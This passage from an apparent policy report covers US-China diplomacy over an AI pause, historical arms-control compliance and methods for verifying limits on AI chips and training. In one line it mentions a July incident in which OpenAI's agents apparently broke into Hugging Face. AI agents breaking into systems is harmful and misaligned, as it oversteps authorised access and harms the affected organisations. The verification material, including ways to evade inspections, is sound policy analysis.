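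CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel on 26 September, and quotes analysts who saw value in the new working groups although the summit brought no major breakthrough. Beijing's own list of eight results included an AI dialogue, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a sponsored supplement in the Los Angeles Times. None of the AI items in the American fact sheet would limit training or chips.

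Relations over chips had worsened by the time Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued rules against remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. According to the Chinese readout, as reported by Global Times (2026), Xi nonetheless asked for closer communication and coordination against AI's safety risks, and repeated that AI must remain under human control.

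Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," or anything that would "control and stifle" super intelligence. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management.

The two statements are not quite comparable, because Trump was rejecting international regulation while Xi was asking for coordination, which can mean anything from sharing contact details to signing a treaty. They therefore don't show that China is cautious and the United States reckless. According to the Chinese readout, both countries also promised to cooperate more on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report, notes that Washington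 had not yet published its own account of the talks, and until it does, China's account is the only source for that promise.

### What Beijing may want

Some American officials and analysts believe that China is racing as fast as it can. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing is uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He told the Los Angeles Times that China is behind because its laboratories lack computing power, not because it chose another path. Some Chinese developers reacted to Mythos with near despair. Washington has also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, in a White House memo in April and a joint advisory by the FBI and two other agencies in September. The White House did not claim in its memo that Beijing had endorsed the practice, and China's Commerce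 Ministry called the American claims groundless.

Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, however, thinks that Chinese leaders see several races and care most about getting AI into factories, robots and other parts of the economy. Spending also suggests this, or at least shows that a race to AGI would be difficult to finance. In May 2026 Sheehan compared OpenAI's valuation of nearly $800 billion with about $20 billion for the leading listed Chinese companies. He also said that the argument continues in Washington because many people there are so convinced of AGI's importance that they suspect a hidden Chinese programme "in the mountains somewhere". Public spending data cannot rule out such a programme.

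A more hopeful interpretation is that China would accept limits that applied equally to both sides. The best evidence is a post of 30 August from Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account demanded proof that American companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any substantive talks. The account also called for a clear line between real security threats and mere competition. The Center for American Progress quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Foreign Minister Wang Yi's definition of fairness after the September summit is also consistent with this interpretation, since it rules out seeking a "unilateral absolute advantage".

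The Center for American Progress argues that Washington has already met much of the demand about American companies, citing the controls on model releases, investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general, and an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. It also suggests that Beijing has a selfish reason to cooperate. The Communist Party probably believes that it has its own laboratories under control, so the rogue AI it has most cause to fear would come from an American company under pressure from investors. This gives China a better reason to want America to slow down than to slow down itself, and it would apply equally to a government that hoped to catch up in the meantime. A government that does not want an agreement could also use the conditions as an excuse, since it can always dispute what counts as a genuine threat.

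Others suspect that Beijing talks about safety mainly to obtain chips. The Geneva delegates changed the subject to export controls, and Xi came to Washington in September wanting looser restrictions on advanced chips. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which China pleads that it is behind and wins concessions, citing its entry into the World Trade Organization. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, attributed the warm reception in Shenzhen to China's need to stop the "spiral of additional export controls".

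China's demand for chips does not prove that its interest in safety is fake. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to frontier computing power. A Chinese official who sincerely wanted a pause would still hesitate to sign one that froze his country in second place with fewer chips. China's behaviour in Geneva is therefore equally consistent with bargaining for hardware and with fearing that a pause would lock in its disadvantage.

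On balance, the public evidence suggests that China is trying to catch up and wants chips, and that parts of its government take the loss of control over AI seriously. It is unknown, possibly even in Beijing, whether that concern would outweigh the other two motives if Washington made a fair offer.

### What Washington may want

American intentions deserve the same suspicion. To Beijing, the remark that whoever wins AI wins everything sounds like a government that is racing, and Trump has repeated the idea of American leadership most times he has spoken about AI. At the forum in Shenzhen, he called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" before rejecting global rules.

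Bessent's words can also be read more cooperatively, to mean that America would consider a pause if China joined. The president does not oppose all international limits. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints the White House fact sheet, records that he argued for arms control negotiations among the United States, Russia and China. He has not publicly proposed anything similar for AI. Before the September talks, the administration suggested a much smaller step. Reuters reported that it wanted to ask American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about AI-directed cyberattacks.

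The suspicion about chips has an American counterpart, which is that Washington would use safety talks to preserve its lead. The *Global Times* made this charge against Amodei, who does not speak for the government. The November chip rules came three days before a summit with AI safety on the agenda, which probably did little to weaken the charge. Garcia Herrero thinks divisions within the administration are behind the latest curbs. If so, the timing may not reflect a plan. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the opposition Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter controls on high-end chips from January.

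### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Any of these governments would make statements about human control, because doing so requires no sacrifice. Actions that involve giving something up would be more informative. The possible explanations for China's statements lead to different expectations about how it would act.

| Event | China is racing | China would accept equal limits | China mainly wants chips |
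|---|---|---|---|
| Washington offers mutual inspections but keeps its chip rules | Beijing refuses | Beijing bargains over the details | Beijing asks for chips first |
| Washington loosens its chip rules | Companies buy chips and train larger models | Talks on limits continue | Interest in the talks fades |
| American companies accept binding limits on training | Chinese companies use the time to catch up | Beijing imposes similar limits | Beijing holds out for a better price |
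| TC260 revises its guidance on training | It stays voluntary | Parts of it become law | Little changes |

The first row is less decisive than it looks, because a government that suspected the inspectors of spying might refuse them even if it wanted a pause. A refusal would mean more if Beijing also turned down checks that exposed few secrets. The fourth row is the easiest to observe from outside, and China could act on it without any agreement. A legal duty to admit independent evaluators during training would restrict Chinese companies whatever the United States did, and would be hard to explain as a bid for chips.

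In November, new American rules gave Beijing a reason to suspend the safety talks if it valued them only as a way to get chips. Xi instead asked for more coordination. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the chip explanation, because Beijing hoped that Trump would restrain his own officials and had good reason to stay friendly while that seemed possible. China's Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures in the same week. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, expected no substantive change from summits and warned against "excessive illusions".

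For the United States, the most useful evidence would be a public offer to accept a verified limit if China accepted the same one. The Center for American Progress proposed a way to prepare for this before the September talks. American officials would brief their Chinese counterparts on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, take questions, and then ask directly whether China was open to pacing AI development. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also thinks honesty about such incidents is a good way to influence China.

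Such an offer would commit the US administration to something the president has spoken against, and a vague Chinese reply could prolong the talks while Chinese companies caught up. A clear refusal, however, would give Bessent the evidence that his 8 September remark lacked.

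## How states have kept agreements they could secretly break

Public statements are weak evidence of whether China would honour a pause, so this section looks at how states have behaved under earlier agreements, especially ones they could break for years before anyone noticed. Two of the four main cases concern the Soviet Union and two concern China.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 10 April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had ended its own programme in November 1969. The British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

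At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants stood ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed likely. An outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 made the United States suspicious, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave inspectors no right to check.

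Proof that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme came in October 1989, when the director of one of its main laboratories defected to Britain. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for more than fourteen years. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was reducing other weapons at the time, repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it. Russia also agreed to open its military laboratories to visits, but its negotiators dragged out the talks on access until the parties gave up in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

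Until mid-1971, American agencies used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret American programme. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that these reports did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat. If he is right, reassurance that the United States was complying would not, alone, have kept the Soviet Union to the convention. This is the most worrying precedent for a pause, because the Soviet government concealed dozens of sites for over a decade and continued even after a defector had exposed them.

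### Missiles, satellites and inspectors

Limits on nuclear missiles worked better, largely because each side could check whether the other was complying. Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on freezing strategic forces failed in 1964. By 1972, satellites could count missile silos, and the two governments agreed to the first strategic arms limits, SALT I, without inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the change to the satellites.

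The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could evade satellites by moving at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it feared espionage. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and sensitive factories.

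To reach an agreement, American negotiators reduced their inspection demands and asked for access to only one Soviet missile production plant, though they knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. A sensor at the plant would detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence.

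By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the treaty, which Russia denied, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

New START, the last agreement on strategic weapons between the United States and Russia, took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, credits New START and several earlier treaties with making relations between Russia and the West more stable and predictable. Russia openly suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, so Washington knew that the checks had stopped. The treaty expired in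 February 2026.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms control is rare even though it would save states a great deal of money. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse to let inspectors in because anyone who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state could always prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors.

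Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that monitors it. If one ignores the discount on future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the work before it succeeds. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. G is how much better off the state is with the weapon than if it is punished for trying to get it, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side of the formula is the expected loss of the reward, because the reward ends if monitors catch the state or the new weapon becomes known.

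Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If secret work has a 10% chance of success, monitoring must detect at least a third of attempts to deter cheating. If the chance rises to 20%, monitoring must detect at least seven in eight. Deterrence therefore requires much more openness when technology makes cheating quicker.

Inspections can also reveal too much. As they reveal more, the monitoring state gains a military advantage, and at some point it would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness provides enough proof of compliance without reaching that point. If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, the two sides could always make a deal, however quickly one of them could arm. That is encouraging for AI, where progress is fast, but it assumes that perfect monitoring is possible and costs almost nothing.

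Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected Saddam himself, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

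Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but not aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown France how low British stocks of war material were. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly provided for comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases.

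Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. The Soviet change of mind over the INF Treaty also suggests that governments can exaggerate what inspections would reveal. But the trade-off explains why a state with nothing to hide might still refuse inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI and treats the resources that monitoring uses as its only drawback. Leaving out the risk to security may make agreement look easier than it would be.

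### A banned gas from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to end production of several ozone-destroying gases by 2010, including CFC-11, which was common in insulating foam. Outsiders can detect violations without entering a country because the gas drifts across borders. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced new emissions to eastern China using atmospheric models and measurements from Gosan in South Korea and the Japanese island of Hateruma.

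Eastern mainland China emitted an estimated 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* gives the yearly averages for the two periods as about 6,400 and 13,400 tonnes, and attributes 40% to 60% of the global increase to the region. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* that its investigators found widespread illegal use of the chemical among Chinese foam makers in 2018.

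Emissions then fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, roughly 10,000 tonnes a year below the 2014–2017 level, according to a later analysis that revised the earlier estimates upwards. Action by Chinese authorities and industry probably helped. But measurements of related gases suggest that production began to decline in 2017 or 2018, so the fall may have started before scientists first reported the global rise in May 2018.

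This precedent is only partly reassuring for a pause. China returned to compliance, and foreign scientists could confirm it without Beijing's permission. But the violation lasted about five years before it became public, and China had little to lose by closing illegal foam suppliers, while giving up a secret lead in AI would be a much greater sacrifice.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

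On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also agreed to hold talks twice a year to review how each government responded to the other's requests for help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. There were no inspections, but victims and security companies could detect break-ins on their own networks and try to identify the hackers.

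China made the promise under pressure. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers in May 2014, and that by the summer of 2015 Washington was preparing sanctions that would have overshadowed Xi's visit.

Chinese hacking began to decline before the pledge. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports from FireEye's data that these groups compromised more than 70 networks in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Nearly half of the fall came before the two presidents met. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) attributes the change to Chinese military reforms and public exposure as well as American pressure. It also found that 13 groups kept breaking into companies in the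 United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. FireEye's figures come largely from its own clients, and more skilful hackers would have been harder to detect.

By 2018 the hacking had returned. That November, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was violating the agreement, although the South China Morning Post reports that he also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. According to Bloomberg, the agency had seen hacking increase again over the previous year, by people based in China and sometimes by the government itself.

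Segal and Laskai suggest two explanations. China may never have intended to stop, and may only have moved the work from easily detected military units to more skilled operators in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have reduced the hacking for diplomatic reasons and resumed once American tariffs and investment restrictions left it with little to gain from restraint. Attacks in Southeast Asia increased in 2015 while those on American networks fell, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first. In either case, the promise alone did not restrain China for long. Its wording also left room for dispute, because a government could defend stealing from a company with military customers as ordinary espionage.

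### China's nuclear record

China carried out its last declared nuclear test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, so it is not in force and inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site, although a global network of seismic and other sensors already operates.

In 2020 the US State Department expressed concern about a high level of activity at Lop Nur, China's test site. In February 2026 it accused China of having conducted a secret explosive test there in June 2020. China denied this, and the organisation that runs the sensor network could not confirm the accusation from its data. Very small explosions are difficult to identify from a distance, so the public evidence does not establish whether China complied.

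China has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. American officials estimate that it has around 600 warheads, compared with several thousand each for the United States and Russia. China says those two countries should reduce their arsenals first. American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

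Acton, McDonald and Vaddi (Carnegie Endowment, 2021) observe that the United States, China and Russia all say they support arms control but disagree deeply about its purposes and preconditions. Trachtenberg is more pessimistic in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), where he argues that China and Russia want to overturn the status quo and so have no interest in the stability Washington hopes to preserve.

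Refusing to sign an agreement is different from breaking one. China may also have refused for the simpler reason that it did not want to make its weaker position permanent, and it could reject a freeze on AI chips for the same reason.

### China's reasons to doubt Washington

China was a party to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, even though international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what would prevent a future president from withdrawing from an AI agreement in the same way.

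Before withdrawing from the INF Treaty, which allowed either party to leave, the United States accused Russia of cheating. But Trump also cited China's missiles as a reason to leave, although China had never joined the treaty. Within weeks of withdrawing, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. In 2024 the US Army sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, within range of the Chinese mainland.

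Neither withdrawal was secret, so monitoring would not have prevented it. China may therefore worry most that Washington would leave after China had made sacrifices it couldn't easily reverse, such as destroying chips or revealing where they are. The CIA's use of inspections in Iraq also gives Beijing reason to be careful about which inspectors it admits.

The United States has a better record in other cases. It gave up its biological weapons before the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and Leitenberg reports that Soviet intelligence never found a hidden American programme.

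### What carries over to AI chips

Some limits on AI would be much easier to check than others. For several of them, the table lists the most similar thing that past agreements controlled.

| Past object of control | Could outsiders see a violation? | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes, during years of construction | New large data centres |
| Missiles in silos | Yes, by satellite | Existing large data centres |
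| Missiles on mobile launchers | Only with inspections | Chips spread across small sites |
| Civilian aircraft factories | Not reliably | Chips that switch from serving customers to training |
| Biological laboratories | Rarely, without a defector | Research on better algorithms |

A limit on new data centres has the best precedent because data centres, like the battleships that earlier treaties limited, are large and take time to build. A ban on large training runs is harder to verify because an existing data centre could start one without changing its exterior. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that a few years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable with the cooperation of both sides.

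AI training has no good equivalent to CFC-11 emissions. It releases heat and uses electricity, but so does a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the wider dilemma of states that want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. This is especially difficult with AI chips because their civilian uses are worth so much.

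Inspecting AI data centres might put fewer military secrets at risk than inspecting missiles did, because companies own most of the centres and many of these sites hold no such secrets. But some hold confidential customer data and the weights of valuable models, and Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work. The researchers recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Both governments would have to do this before an agreement, when they would still have reasons to put the two together.

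### Governments and firms

The Soviet government ran the biological weapons programme itself, whereas the evidence on CFC-11 points to companies that Chinese authorities failed to police. Responsibility is less clear in the hacking cases. In 2017, American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese cybersecurity company. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether such people work for the state, their employer or themselves, and the words "knowingly support" in the 2015 pledge allowed either government to disown them.

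Frontier training would be harder than foam production to hide from one's own government because of its scale. A large secret run in China would therefore probably have official approval, or at least someone in authority who chose to ignore it. A company could more easily hide a small violation, such as training a modest model on smuggled chips.

A government's response when a violation is discovered gives some evidence of whether it took part. A government that had been deceived by a company could close the site, release its records and let outsiders confirm that the work had stopped. Moscow's denials and refusal to open its laboratories were typical of a government protecting its own programme. But a government might also refuse access to protect unrelated secrets, as Iraq did, or let a company take the blame to hide its own part. Even if the company were responsible, the violation would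 be no less dangerous to the other side.

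## Counting chips and checking how they are used

To check compliance with a compute pause, inspectors would have to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, confirm that declared chips stay in place, check what those chips compute, and look for undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for doing this and finds more work on monitoring declared chips than on new production or hidden sites.

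| Task | What inspectors measure | Whose cooperation they need | What else they may learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Declarations, sales records, counts on site | Chip companies, resellers, data-centre owners | Who buys what | Usable now |
| Follow new chips | Factory output and shipments | Factories and their governments | Production volumes, customers | Usable now |
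| Confirm location | Serial numbers, signal delays | Data-centre owners, chip designers | Layout of the site | Inspections now, signal delays in about a year |
| Check computation | Network traffic, repeated jobs | Data-centre owners, AI companies | Model weights, methods, customer data | Human inspectors now, most technical tools in one to five years |
| Find undeclared sites | Buildings, cooling, electricity, testimony | Nobody for satellites, utilities for power records | Unrelated sites, perhaps military ones | Usable now for large sites |

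### Finding existing chips and following new ones

Epoch AI's public records, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them, but found which buildings house the chips for only 15%. That share is low partly because its researchers looked only for large data centres and relied on permits, company documents and satellite images. A government could do better by requiring owners to declare their chips and comparing the declarations with the sales records of companies such as Nvidia.

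Sales records become less useful the further a chip travels from its maker. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write that some customers buy Nvidia's chips directly, some buy from server builders such as Dell, and others go through a few big distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. They consider it infeasible to follow the paperwork for every chip, and they rate document checks as low in effectiveness because sellers can forge papers or hide behind complicated company structures.

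Their study is about enforcing American export controls, where the opponent is usually a smuggler. They expect the same methods to help with international agreements, but a government that wanted to hide chips would have far more resources than a smuggler and could order its companies to keep false records.

New chips are easier to follow because few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could already track each chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation, and that the parties could halt production at any factory where this proved impossible. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the corresponding rules in Plan A. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The article compares these rules to US regulation of addictive medicines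 such as Xanax.

These checks would show a rival government how many chips each factory makes and who orders them. That information is commercially valuable but much less sensitive than the contents of a model. Access is the larger problem, especially to the Chinese factories whose output outsiders have to estimate.

### Confirming that declared chips stay in place

On-site inspection is the oldest method and needs no new technology. Inspectors visit a data centre, compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with their records, and test that the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective but expensive and invasive. Inspectors also need to know beforehand which chips should be there, so a poor initial count makes every later inspection less reliable.

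A criminal case from 2026 shows why inspectors should test the machines as well as look at them. American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group showed inspectors non-working replicas of the servers after the real ones had left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

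Inspectors could also stay outside and ask for chips to come to them. They would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. Avellar and Grunewald consider this highly effective too, although nobody has yet used it for export controls. The number of requests can be small. If a share *f* of the chips has gone missing, the chance that *n* random requests include at least one missing chip is

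1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the chips were missing, sixty requests would reveal the shortfall about 95% of the time. Owners' staff already know how to take a chip out of a working server because they replace faulty ones, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips.

Timing a chip's replies to messages makes it possible to check its location continuously. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a cryptographic key that identifies it. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner reveals only an approximate location, and nobody has to enter the building. Engineers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5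 million a year. In March 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported chips.

The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it would miss a diversion during shipping. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a capable opponent could distort the measurements. Scher and Thiergart warn that the check fails if somebody extracts a chip's secret key, and they think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first. Beijing would also have little reason to trust servers run by Nvidia, and Huawei's chips would need an equivalent system that Washington trusted. The one-year estimate therefore fits American export controls better than a treaty between rivals.

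Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking signal delays routinely, inspecting by video occasionally, and visiting when something looks wrong.

### Checking what the chips compute

Knowing a chip's location is not enough to tell whether it is serving customers or training a model. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, a kind of bookkeeping that would help. A data centre records every job its chips perform, and auditors test whether the records are true. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

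Records of chip use would have to be very accurate. A data centre with 100,000 H100s working at 50% of peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in thirty days. If its operator could account for 95% of that, the rest would be 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times the Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft. To rule out a run of that threshold size in that month, the operator would have to account for more than 99.2%.

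Auditors could test the records by repeating a random sample of jobs and comparing the results. By the formula above, 300 repetitions would have about a 95% chance of catching an operator who had misdescribed 1% of its jobs, provided that repeating a misdescribed job always exposed it. But repeating a job requires the code, the data and often the model's weights, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. Auditors would have to repeat the jobs on computers that both governments trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

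Other designs try to reduce what auditors see. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes attaching a device to every cable that carries data between a cluster and the outside world. The device computes a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor can later ask for the data behind a particular hash, and a secure facility examines that data and reports only whether it complies. The system is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the cluster unnoticed, but it would not show everything that happens inside.

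Inspectors may also be able to make large training runs impractical without looking at any code. Chips that train a model together exchange huge volumes of numerical updates, while text answers contain little data. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips so that the groups could still answer questions but not train efficiently together. Scher and Thiergart find this promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring. Distributed training methods that send fewer updates would make these limits less effective.

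Scher and Thiergart also discuss a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and compares the chip's memory with the declared job. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that engineers could in principle build from off-the-shelf parts and that keeps confidential data inside the facility. It would still need guards and inspectors to make sure the equipment was wired correctly.

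Tests so far are small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware company that works in this field, describes the company's pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

Estimates of when such tools will be ready vary widely. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for the technology in Plan A. Harack and colleagues allow five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart estimate less than two years for the secure processor but years of research for the vast majority of methods.

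The estimates differ partly because they cover different tasks. Two years may be enough to build a device that works when the data-centre owner cooperates. It takes longer to build one that withstands a hostile intelligence service and install it in every large data centre. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so their scheme has to cover small data centres too. A government that signed an agreement next year would probably lack the full system for most of the agreement's early years.

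### Looking for undeclared sites

Checks on declared chips do not cover a data centre that inspectors don't know about. International nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when they concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency then began to assess each country as a whole, using many kinds of information.

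For AI, satellites are the natural starting point because a state can use them without its rival's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one tool among several, and as an independent check on what companies publish. They work well for big sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten explain that its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. A data centre with 1,000 has cooling equipment similar to that on the roofs of hospitals and supermarkets. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones.

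Electricity records have the same weakness for small data centres, and obtaining them requires help from utilities, which a rival state could refuse. There are also many more small data centres to examine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

They conclude that inspectors could find most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them. If somebody was, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest of these would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

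Ordinary phones and laptops are a lesser worry for now. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could assemble that many in secret.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Much of the planned equipment is needed only because companies want to keep their secrets from the inspectors. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments could drop this secrecy requirement. Under its proposal, called whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change them. They could also question employees and examine the hardware.

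The companies already collect most of this information. Choussat and Khoja claim that most of the companies record what employees type and see on their screens, and that developers routinely keep logs of their experiments. AI tools could search these records and pass anything suspicious to a person.

Such inspectors could verify compliance with rules that can't be checked by counting chips or FLOP. For example, they could examine the jobs that used the most compute to see whether AI systems were designing their own successors without supervision. They could also see which abilities a company was trying to improve in post-training (the training that follows a model's main training run), and allow work on safety while forbidding work on more general capabilities.

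The obvious drawback is that each government would learn how the other's companies build their models. Official access would probably make more difference than Choussat and Khoja suggest. They argue that it would change little because states can already steal most of this information through hacking, bribery or pressure on employees. But a spy gets only fragments, and a company can close a leak once it finds one, whereas an inspector who can read everything has a complete and current account. The United States would give away more because its companies are ahead, and China would keep what it had learned if the agreement collapsed.

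Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand for more than two decades. But those inspectors did not need to know how the weapons worked, and negotiators of the INF Treaty took care to hide the design of permitted missiles. The precedent is therefore stronger for counting chips than for reading code.

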